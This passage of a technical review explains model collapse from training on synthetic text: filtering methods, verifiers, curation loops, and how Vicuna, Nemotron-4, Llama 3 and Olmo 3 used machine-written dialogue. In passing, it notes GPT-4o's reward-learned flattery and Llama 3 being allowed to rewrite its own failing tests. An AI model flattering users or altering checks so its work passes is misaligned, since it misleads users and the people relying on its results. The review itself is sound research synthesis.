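The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when very little of the web was machine-written. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages, then people wrote about one in eleven of the pages it flagged in July 2026. Where machine-written text is rare, a larger share of the flags are wrong. On .edu sites, the detector flagged 0.57% of pages in early 2021 and 1.03% in early 2026, so more than half of the recent flags could be errors. However, each figure is based on fewer than 20 flagged pages.

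The team ran 62,370 of the pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 90%.

In partially synthetic dialogue, curators can usually label the replies reliably because they generated them. Labels on the human half are less certain, since crowdworkers and users sometimes paste in machine-written text. A curator who deletes every message flagged as machine-written will lose some human text and keep some machine text.

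The original tests of the methods below used articles, summaries, maths problems or images, not conversations between users and a chatbot. For dialogue, the most direct evidence still comes from Hancock's satisfaction filter, which undid less than a third of the harm done by training on the bot's own replies.

### Keeping the texts that repeat themselves least

The cheapest of these filters needs no detector and no language model. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, ranks texts by their entropy rate, the average amount of new information per word. At each word i in a text of n words, a program finds the shortest run of words starting there that hasn't already appeared in the text. If Λᵢ is the length of that run, the estimated entropy rate is

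$$\hat H = \frac{n\,\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

In "it is blue it is red", the runs have lengths 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The fourth is 3 because "it is" has appeared before but "it is red" hasn't. The lengths add up to 9, which gives 1.7 bits per word, compared with 2.6 for six different words.

To test the filter, Mitchell ran three training loops for six generations, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each generation, the model generated 80 long texts on 40 fixed topics, and each loop used a different rule to select 40 of them to train the next model. The loops added no human text after the start. One loop selected texts at random, one selected those with the highest entropy rate, and one selected those where the model's next-word predictions were least certain. The last rule resembles an established method that requires access to the model's probabilities. A later run kept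 the texts that gzip, an ordinary file compressor, compressed least.

The table describes the sixth generation's texts. The last three columns show the change compared with random choice.

| Rule for choosing training texts | Entropy rate (bits per word) | Distinct three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Model's own uncertainty | 1.16 | +7% | +4% | -3% |
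| Least compressible | – | +17% | +17% | -7% |
| Highest entropy rate | 1.43 | +42% | +30% | -19% |

In a 1,500-word text, a score of 0.79 means that a run of words has to be about 13 words long, on average, before it differs from everything earlier in the text. At 1.43, about 7 words are enough.

Ranking texts by the model's own uncertainty was almost the same as choosing at random, because the standard deviation of the uncertainty scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one round of fine-tuning. Rejecting the texts with the most repeated four-word sequences didn't help either.

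The entropy filter slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The texts it chose averaged 3.98 bits per word from the original model's output, but only 1.43 by generation six. The filter didn't protect the model's abilities either, as accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 73% to about 65% in all three loops. A judge model rated the filtered loop's texts slightly more coherent than the unfiltered ones, but both scores were low, at 2.35 and 2.20 out of 5. Each rule was tested in only one loop, so the significance tests don't show how much the results would vary between runs. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model put the three rules in the same order.

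Mitchell also compared the entropy rate with the model's uncertainty as the unfiltered loop deteriorated. Their rank correlation within topics was 0.454, and it was positive in 30 of 39 topics. The two measures agreed moderately, but both measure predictability, not quality.

The agreement disappeared when a model repeatedly rephrased existing texts instead of writing new ones. Both measures still fell on average, so the entropy rate did reflect the decline. But rephrasing made the texts within each generation so alike on the surface that the entropy rate could no longer be used to choose which ones to keep. Yang's team used a similar process, rewriting human answers in a model's own words, so this filter would probably be of little use there.

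There are two more obstacles to using the estimate on dialogue. Like UltraChat's diversity score, it misses repetition between texts, so Mitchell recommends removing near-duplicates first. Chatbot replies are also too short, because the estimate runs high on short texts and Mitchell discarded anything under 1,500 words. A curator could join many replies into one long text, which would also reveal phrases repeated between replies, but Mitchell didn't try this. The study's "conversational" category, one of four, contains long pieces of continuous writing rather than exchanges.

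### Weighting texts by a detector's doubts

Researchers can also use a detector to weight texts instead of accepting or rejecting each one. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) gave texts that looked human-written a better chance of entering the training set.

They first repeated the Wikipedia loop with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, to see how much the damage depends on the method for choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search looks for the most likely sequence. The other methods choose at random, either from all tokens (plain sampling) or from the most likely ones. "Top 50" allows the 50 most likely tokens, and "top 95%" allows the smallest group that has 95% of the probability. The variety score falls when a text repeats word sequences, and human text scores 88.8.

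| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 variety | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 29.3 | – | 13.4 | – |
| Greedy | 82.7 | 0.7 | 90.2 | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 10.9 | 88.9 | 2.9 |
| Plain sampling | 58.6 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Top 50 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Top 95% | 49.0 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 47.4 |

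Every row below the first shows results after nine rounds of training on synthetic text alone. Beam search, which Shumailov's team used, did far more damage than any of the random methods, so collapse looked faster in the original experiment than it is under ordinary settings. Even lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduced variety to about 25.

Plain sampling barely harmed SmolLM2, but it gave GPT-2 the worst perplexity of the random methods. It preserves a model's low-probability outputs, including mistakes. GPT-2's variety score of 99.8 is higher than that of human text because its output had become incoherent, so a high variety score isn't always a good sign.

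For the main experiment, each training pool contained human and synthetic text without labels. The detector, a small model that had learned from the output of 27 language models, was right about 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 86% on unfamiliar ones. If q(xᵢ) is its estimate of the probability that a machine wrote text xᵢ, the chance of drawing that text is

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q(x_i))^b}{\sum_j (1-q(x_j))^b}$$

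The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to call too much text machine-written. A text rated 20% likely to be machine-written is eight times as likely to be drawn as one rated 90% when b = 1, and 64 times as likely when b = 2. The team drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, allowing each text to appear up to ten times.

When half the pool was human text, models trained on the whole pool got steadily worse, but models trained on a weighted sample of it did not. After nine rounds, GPT-2's perplexity in the plain sampling test was 26% lower with weighting than with training on the whole pool. In the other three tests it was only 1.5% to 4.5% lower, probably because the new human text added in every round was already preventing most of the damage.

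The weighted models also did better than models trained on data from which a perfect detector had removed all synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the weighted training sets were three times as large as the human half of the pool, so extra training may explain part of the advantage.

In dialogue data, this method is better suited to user turns than to replies. If a model wrote every reply, a good detector will give them all low weights, and their relative weights will depend on how closely each one resembles human writing, which may have little to do with whether it answers the question.

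### Ignoring words the model already expects

Some developers propose watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a model adds to its output so that others can recognise it. Xie and Hu list filtering by watermark among the possible remedies for collapse, but it works only if the companies that generate the text take part. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training loss so that nobody has to identify synthetic text.

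They had noticed that a model assigns higher probabilities to its own writing than to unfamiliar text. Their loss therefore skips any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold γ:

$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, the model gave probabilities of 0.5 to "It", 0.9 to "is", 0.6 to "blue" and 0.9 to the full stop. With γ = 0.85, it would learn only from "It" and "blue".

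A bell curve shows why this might preserve variety. If each round of a loop shrinks the variance by 8%, discarding every number within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean raises the variance of the rest by about 8.6%, which almost cancels the loss. But the threshold has to be right. In the team's simulation, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the shrinking, but with 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

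They tested the method on two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and a small Gemma 3. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and they added one new batch of human text. The human share of the training set therefore fell from 100% to about a sixth. One dataset came from Wikipedia, and another mixed Wikipedia text with common-sense and school maths problems.

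The claim that this loss lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data comes from a test of factual memory. The model reads a passage and must give a true continuation a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 50%. The team counted a score below 75% as failure. On the batch of text that the model had rewritten at every stage, Llama fell to that threshold between the first and second generations with the ordinary loss, and after about three generations with the new one. However, the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

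The results on broader benchmarks are less encouraging, because the new loss function already did better before any synthetic text was added to the training data. Its lead at the end therefore doesn't prove that it slowed collapse. This table gives the average of three tests for the Wikipedia dataset.

| Model and loss | Human text only (%) | After five synthetic rounds (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
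| Llama, ordinary loss | 65.9 | 59.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama, new loss | 67.8 | 61.1 | 6.7 |
| Gemma, ordinary loss | 67.6 | 60.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma, new loss | 68.9 | 61.5 | 7.4 |

The new loss improved both models, but their scores fell at least as much as they did with the ordinary loss. It did keep word frequencies closer to those in the original Wikipedia text, which is better evidence that it limits drift.

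When a chatbot learns from another company's model, the loss would probably do little to stop it from picking up that model's style. If the model often uses bold headings, they would be unfamiliar to the chatbot at first, so it would learn them in the usual way until it could predict them with high confidence.

### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier is a person, program or model that decides which synthetic examples to keep. In subjects such as coding, a program can check an answer by running it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how many mistakes a verifier can make and still be useful.

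Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. Suppose the generating model is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct answers then make up most of the training data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below

$$p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, the new model learns the right rule if p is below this breakdown point, p*, and the opposite rule if p is above it. Without a verifier, p* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises p* to 0.75, so the new model can still learn the right rule when the generating model is wrong almost three-quarters of the time. p* depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ, because the theory assumes that the curator can always generate more data to replace what the verifier rejects.

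Because open-ended replies aren't simply right or wrong and real datasets are limited, the team tried two harder tasks. In one, a model learned to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% in 20% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate 19% of the time. Like Hancock's chatbot, the model could produce good answers but couldn't pick them out.

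A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that had written them. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Other tests weakened the verifier by letting through a share of the wrong answers. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones.

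The other task was summarising news. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large dataset, had it summarise all the articles, and compared three ways of choosing summaries:

- A comparison with the human summary of the same article worked best. An eighth of the synthetic summaries, chosen this way, trained a better model than all the human ones did. But this method needs a human summary of every article, so it doesn't save anyone the cost of writing them.
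- Llama-2 kept the summaries it found most predictable. The resulting model was better than the original.
- Llama-3, a better summariser, kept the ones it found most predictable. This worked about as well as choosing at random.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to the strengths and weaknesses of Llama-2's text. They recommend estimating the breakdown point before training, because it predicted the final results well. A curator could do this for dialogue by having people label a few hundred replies and counting how many good and bad ones the verifier keeps.

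Choosing predictable summaries with Llama-2 is almost the opposite of Mitchell's rule, which favours texts with the most new information per word. Both methods improved results on the measure their researchers cared about. The summaries were scored by their overlap with human-written ones, but their variety was not measured.

Feng and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Ulmer and colleagues that used measures of conversation quality to filter synthetic dialogue. They cite it as an example of verification in practice, not as a test of how accurate the verifier has to be.

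### Repeated checking

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a training loop that uses the same imperfect verifier in every round. In its version of linear regression, the verifier accepts any answer close enough to the one it would have given. Early rounds usually help if the first model had little data, because filtering removes some of its random error. But the model's answers gradually move towards the verifier's, and eventually the model shares the verifier's errors.

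Suppose the first model's estimate is off by 1.0 and the verifier's by 0.3. The loop can reduce the error to 0.3 but can't hold it below that. If the first model's estimate were off by only 0.1, the same verifier would eventually make it worse. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model's estimate moves but doesn't change its final value.

Yi and colleagues found early gains in practice too. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its final digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 originals, while retraining without the filter produced badly degraded digits. The filtered model could improve because the verifier supplied information that the 500 digits lacked.

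In maths reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a reward model to filter a constant amount of synthetic data in each round, and performance rose and then fell. When the amount increased from round to round, performance changed more smoothly and mostly rose. Kongsilp's agents followed a similar course, even with the improved judge.

### Selection as a cause of collapse

The main objection to filtering is that selection narrows the data too, even when every choice is reasonable. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which users see K outputs, pick a favourite, and thereby decide what the next model learns from. Image services such as Midjourney work much like this, showing four pictures and letting the user enlarge one. In the theory, each output x has a reward r(x), and users choose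 output k with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the model is retrained only on the chosen outputs, the average reward rises towards its maximum and the variation in reward disappears, so the model eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward. Users who share their favourite outputs would therefore train the model towards their preferences without meaning to. When there are very many candidates to choose from, t rounds of this process give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty for departing from the original model, and the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

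Training on the replies users choose can nearly eliminate a style, even if users only slightly prefer the alternative. Suppose a chatbot writes half its replies as lists and half as prose, and users who see one of each choose the list 60% of the time. If the chatbot writes two replies to each question and only the chosen one is kept for training, lists make up 55% of the next training set. If each new model copies these proportions exactly, the share of lists reaches 89% after ten rounds and almost 99% after twenty, even though users offered both styles still choose prose 40% of the time.

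Human data limits the shift toward lists. If half of every training set consists of human replies, evenly divided between lists and prose, the share of lists settles at 55%. If only a tenth is human, it settles at 79%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the real data, provided there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) curated examples for each real one, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, real data would have to make up more than three-quarters of the training set. The proof doesn't cover smaller shares, but the example with lists shows that they may still limit the shift.

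They illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and simulated users chose 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes displaced every other category within ten rounds. They then rewarded images that the classifier could confidently assign to any category. This reward did not explicitly favour any category, but the proportions still became increasingly unequal because some categories are easier to recognise. Similarly, keeping only the replies that a judge model rates as clear could gradually remove subjects that are hard to explain.

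When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the ten categories stayed about equally common. Selection still raised the average reward, which then levelled off.

Ferbach's team ran no experiments on text. The closest real case in dialogue is GPT-4o's flattery, though that model learned from a reward rather than by imitating chosen outputs. Some users may also pick misleading examples on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the image loop with curators who did this. Adding real photographs brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited number of them was not enough to undo the manipulation.

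## How released chat models mixed human and machine dialogue

Developers of released chat models filter and select machine-written replies in many of these ways, usually to improve test scores rather than to prevent collapse. They report where the questions and answers came from, which unwanted habits they had to remove, and how much of the text people wrote.

### Vicuna and the conversations people shared

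In March 2023, researchers from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot that learned from ChatGPT's replies to other people. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early Meta model, on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted to ShareGPT.com. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports a training set of about 70,000 conversations and a training cost of about $300. The team's later instructions, mirrored on GitLink, give a figure of 125,000, so the collection seems to have grown.

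The team cleaned the data only lightly. They converted the web pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings, lists and bold type, and removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations. They also split long conversations into segments of up to 2,048 tokens, so some training examples probably began mid-conversation. They computed the training loss only on ChatGPT's replies.

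Users probably posted the chats they found most useful or entertaining to ShareGPT, so it is not a random sample of what people ask. Ferbach and colleagues studied this kind of selection, which in ShareGPT's case happened before the developers filtered anything.

The Vicuna team had GPT-4 write test questions, chose 80 of them, and then had GPT-4 grade the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. LMSYS called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths.

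### Confident answers with the wrong facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such training gives a model ChatGPT's abilities or only its style. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

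The questions in this dataset were varied. When the team compared each user message with its closest match in the dataset, the average BLEU score was 8 out of 100, versus 61 in a well-known instruction dataset, so a narrow range of questions is unlikely to explain the results.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but larger base models continued to help.

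Results were much less favourable on tests of knowledge. On Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. The trained models also did no better than the base models on exam questions and coding problems.

Imitation worked much better when the training data resembled the test. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, and training on these raised the larger model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27. Part of that gain may come from learning the expected format, because ChatGPT worked from ten examples in the benchmark's validation set.

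Style passed on easily, as this table shows. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure (%) | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13 | 50 | 81 | 83 |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2 | 40 | 48 | 55 |
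| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was entirely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the error. The team also warns that training a model to give answers its knowledge doesn't support may teach it to guess.

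Feuer and Hegde later found the same pattern, with exam scores barely moving when they changed the generating model for WildChat. But the title *The False Promise* is too broad a judgement on synthetic replies. Gudibande and colleagues themselves expected imitation to work better with a stronger base model, and thought matching ChatGPT broadly would take far more data, of higher quality and greater variety. Later developers had both the stronger base models and the data.

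### Nemotron-4 and its 20,000 human-annotated examples

Nvidia turned its largest base model of 2024 into a chatbot using fine-tuning and preference data that was over 98% synthetic, according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). People annotated only about 20,000 examples. Nvidia used half of these for supervised fine-tuning. The other half formed HelpSteer2, a mostly machine-written dataset that Kazdan's team later used in its collapse experiments. People mainly contributed ratings to HelpSteer2, which Nvidia used to train a reward model that then graded synthetic data.

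The 98% figure is high partly because so much of the data was code. Fine-tuning began with about 800,000 synthetic coding examples, followed by a general mixture of 200,000. If all 10,000 human-annotated fine-tuning examples went into the general mixture, they made up 5% of it.

Some of the prompts came from real users, through a public collection of chatbot conversations called LMSYS-Chat-1M. For the rest, Nvidia had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, write prompts based on 3,000 topics and thousands of programming and maths keywords. The reward model rated Mixtral's answers to the synthetic prompts as more helpful, on average, than its answers to the real ones. Nvidia concludes that real users ask harder questions, so a dataset built only from machine-written prompts may be too easy.

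The synthetic conversations had three turns, with one model alternately playing the user and the assistant. As in UltraChat, the developers had to give the simulated user a personality. They also deleted polite phrases such as "Thank you for..." from its messages to make them more like those of real users. The reward model scored each conversation, and the developers discarded those below a threshold. They masked the user turns during training.

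The model wrote these conversations with greedy decoding, which destroyed nearly all variety in Drayson's Wikipedia loop. Nvidia repeated the process far fewer times and supplied a wide range of topics, which probably helped keep the subject matter varied, but varied topics do less to vary the style of the answers.

Nvidia used successive models to generate the data. Mixtral generated the first dataset, which Nvidia used to train an early version of Nemotron. That version outperformed Mixtral and generated the data for the next one. The technical report calls this a "self-reinforcing flywheel effect" and concludes that a teacher's ability doesn't limit the student's. However, the base model was still in pre-training, so each round of fine-tuning started from a better base. The result shows that a strong base model can surpass a weaker teacher, but not that a fixed model can keep improving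 by training on its own output.

The final stage is closer to repeated training of one model. Over three rounds of preference training, each starting from the previous round's model, maths accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.8% and then 92.3%. The MT-Bench conversation score rose from 8.21 to 8.31, then fell to 8.22, while coding accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.3%, then rose to 73.2%. The technical report describes continued improvement, which is true of the overall trend, though not every score rose in every round.

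Trained annotators compared the finished Nemotron model with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. They preferred Nemotron in 28% of comparisons and GPT-4 in 25%, and the rest were ties. A chatbot trained on over 98% synthetic data could therefore compete with a leading model from the previous year.

### Six rounds of Llama 3

Meta repeated its process more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. A round combined human judgements with replies from the latest models:

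1. Annotators chatted with several versions of the model, compared two replies at each turn, and often improved the better one. They edited it themselves or told the model how to revise it.
2. The team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each annotator's prompt, one of the best available versions of Llama wrote between 10 and 30 replies, and the reward model picked one.
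4. The team fine-tuned the next chatbot on the chosen replies, along with synthetic data for particular skills and small amounts of human-curated data. They then trained it on the newest comparisons.

This loop combined the two regimes from the collapse experiments, accumulating data and replacing it. The reward model's training data accumulated comparisons from every round, while the chatbot's preference training used only the latest batches. People also added new prompts and judgements in each round, so the loop never relied on machine-generated data alone.

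Llama wrote most of the training data. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual part, and most of those were open-ended prompts. The rest was selected Llama replies (18.8%), translated reasoning problems (34.6%), and material adapted from other language tasks (44.2%).

Choosing the best of many replies can make a habit much more common in a single round. Suppose one reply in ten contains an emoji, and the reward model always ranks those replies first. With ten candidates, 65% of the chosen replies will contain an emoji, and with 30 candidates, 96% will. A real reward model would have a weaker preference, but Meta's team found excessive emojis and exclamation marks in the early rounds and wrote rules to remove or change the affected examples. The data also contained too many apologies. Because some were appropriate, the team didn't delete them all, but searched for phrases such as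 "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and adjusted how often they appeared.

The team also used models to filter examples, keeping any that scored in the top quarter on the reward model or got full marks from Llama. The two methods often selected different examples, and accepting either one's choices found the most good ones. To remove near-duplicates, the team grouped similar conversations and ranked each group by quality and difficulty, then worked down each list, dropping any conversation whose embedding was too close to one already kept. This detects repetition between conversations, but it misses shared habits of style if the subjects differ.

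A stricter filter for coding replies lowered benchmark scores. An earlier version of Llama judged each reply's correctness and style, and the team kept only those with perfect marks. Scores fell mainly because this removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. The team recovered the loss by revising some of the most difficult examples until they passed. In Ferbach's image loop, an apparently neutral reward had an effect similar to the filter's.

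The most direct evidence on self-training comes from coding. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 improved a lot when they were trained on a larger model's answers. But training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own answers didn't help and could make it worse.

Meta then ran the code to add information from outside the model. Software checked each program for errors and ran tests on it, and Llama had to revise any solution that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Only conversations that passed every check entered the training set, which grew to about a million. Llama also wrote the tests and was allowed to change them after a failure, so a solution and its test could share the same mistake.

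### Olmo 3 and regenerated answers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data as well as its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Ai2 built a chatbot, Olmo 3 Instruct, and a model that reasons before it answers, Olmo 3 Think. Ai2 has since released newer models, but those in its *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) are base models, not chatbots.

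The supervised fine-tuning set for Instruct has about 2.15 million prompts, of which 302,406 (14%) come from WildChat. The team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1. WildChat makes up about 4% of the 2.27 million examples for the smaller Think model, because maths and coding problems dominate. DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies to chat and safety prompts, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote those for maths, coding and precise instructions.

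The Think data also includes 6,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers had written answers as well as questions. Ai2 kept the questions and had DeepSeek R1 answer them, which turned a mostly human dataset into a partially synthetic one.

Real users' questions were still valuable. In tests on an earlier Olmo model, the team started with 100,000 mixed examples and added up to 100,000 more from one source at a time. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8% to 19.2%, while none of the seven other additions raised it above 6.8%. But WildChat also supplied more replies in the general chat style that judge models tend to reward, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of human questions.

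Supervised fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model covered 45.4 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the largest imitation set in *The False Promise*. After that training, imitating more replies from Qwen3-32B, one of the few open models that showed its reasoning, made Olmo 3 Think worse.

For each prompt, Ai2 paired a preferred reply from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Preference training on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 70.1 to 72.7. This suggests that replies a model no longer benefits from copying can still improve it when training contrasts them with worse ones.

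The same principle explains a failure in the data for Instruct. Ai2 updated an older method in which several models answered each prompt and a GPT model judged the answers, but the new pairs were no better than the old ones. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the pairs contained little contrast because nearly all the answers were good. When the team included weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4.

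Preference data can also teach a chatbot to ramble, because large models write longer answers than small ones and judges tend to favour the longer answer. For the chat and multi-turn examples, Ai2 kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. The filter lowered some maths scores at first, but staff preferred the shorter answers, and the model performed better after reinforcement learning.

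### Models that give another company's name

Imitation can also teach a chatbot the wrong identity. If a logged conversation includes a user asking who made the chatbot and the answer is OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning on it makes the new chatbot more likely to give the same answer, even if another company trained it. LMSYS said that Vicuna might have trouble identifying itself.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 removed examples that mentioned other model developers or a training cutoff date. Before training the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team filtered the data again to remove replies that gave the chatbot another identity and irrelevant requests, such as making a photo. They also added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. Ettinger and colleagues say that maintaining a model's identity takes meaningful work when so much of its training data comes from other models.

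This filter was one of several. The table shows how much each step removed from two batches of WildChat prompts prepared for Olmo 3 Think. The content filters include the search for other models' identities and cutoff dates.

| Step | Prompts already used in Tulu 3 | Newly added prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 57,407 | 74,997 |
| Empty or cut-off replies | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Domain checks, including unsafe messages | 14.6% | 48.1% |
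| Content filters | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Too many Chinese characters | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| After filtering | 45,917 | 36,417 |

The last filter removed replies in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, because Ai2 wanted Olmo 3 Think to answer in English. Another rule targeted Chinese political values in the reasoning text. Both traits could come from the Chinese models that wrote the replies.

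The team also looked for extreme repetition, such as a sentence that appeared ten or more times in one reply. They found it in about 0.1% of QwQ's responses, including some with correct final answers. But they deliberately kept repeated questions that had different answers. Many maths problems appeared 16 times with a different solution each time, which gave the model several ways to reach a result.

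A program can easily find a company's name, but names are only the most visible trait a model inherits. These filters would not remove Qwen's frequent use of headings and bold type, or the hidden preferences that Cloud and colleagues found in number sequences. Open data at least lets outsiders look for the cause of a problem. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used Olmo's published training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test targeted fixes.

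### What developers report about collapse and variety

Nvidia and Meta report that their models improved over successive training rounds rather than collapsed. The closest case to collapse is Llama 3, which did not benefit from training on its own coding answers, but this was not a decline over many generations. Olmo 3 had trouble with additional Qwen replies, but those came from another developer's model, so Olmo 3 was not reinforcing its own output.

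All three developers brought in information that the collapse experiments excluded. Nvidia kept improving the base model, Meta collected new human judgements in each round, and Ai2 took replies from several outside models. All three also filtered heavily. Their success is good evidence that a loop with these safeguards can produce better chatbots for a few rounds, but it doesn't show which safeguard mattered most.

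It also provides little evidence about variety, because developers mostly tried to control the range of their training data instead of measuring the range of the finished chatbot's replies. Nvidia drew up lists of topics, and Meta removed similar conversations. Ai2 measured something close to variety, but only in maths. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter Think model's word choices became more predictable, but it solved more competition problems than before when allowed up to 32 attempts at each. A model can therefore become more predictable and still find a wider range of correct solutions. It would take a separate test to show whether its stories or advice also became more alike.

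*Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent recipe, reports that the model itself regenerated none of its supervised fine-tuning data. This rules out direct self-training at that stage, but the model can still inherit habits from whichever models wrote the data.

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) found that synthetic text only partly protected a model's existing skills. Before training the 120-billion-parameter Jupiter-N, its developers tested their data on a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Training on new tasks cut the smaller model's instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1% and its maths accuracy from 85.8% to 81.7%. Adding "synthetic replay", which was meant to preserve old skills, raised the instruction-following score to 88.2%, but maths accuracy slipped further to 81.1%. These trials also changed other training settings, so the data alone may not explain the differences. For the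 full model, the developers added some of the base model's original training data and more instruction examples, and it then followed instructions better than the base model.

### The supply of real conversations

ShareGPT, which made Vicuna possible, has become less acceptable as a source. Nvidia still used opening messages from ShareGPT in 2024, but Ai2 removed ShareGPT prompts from one of the collections it used for Olmo 3 because of their "questionable provenance". Ai2 had done the same for Tulu 3, the earlier recipe that Feuer and Hegde compared with Re-Wild.

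WildChat has clearer permission from its users, but cleaning removes many of its million conversations. To train their simulated user, Suh and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations from which the publishers had already removed toxic material. Dropping exact duplicates left 826,319, and keeping only English left 474,405. They then removed formulaic requests that users had copied and pasted, which were not useful for learning how people write. This cut more than a third of the English conversations and left 301,396.

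Ai2 limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts in its preference data for Instruct. Its only explanation for the limit is a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

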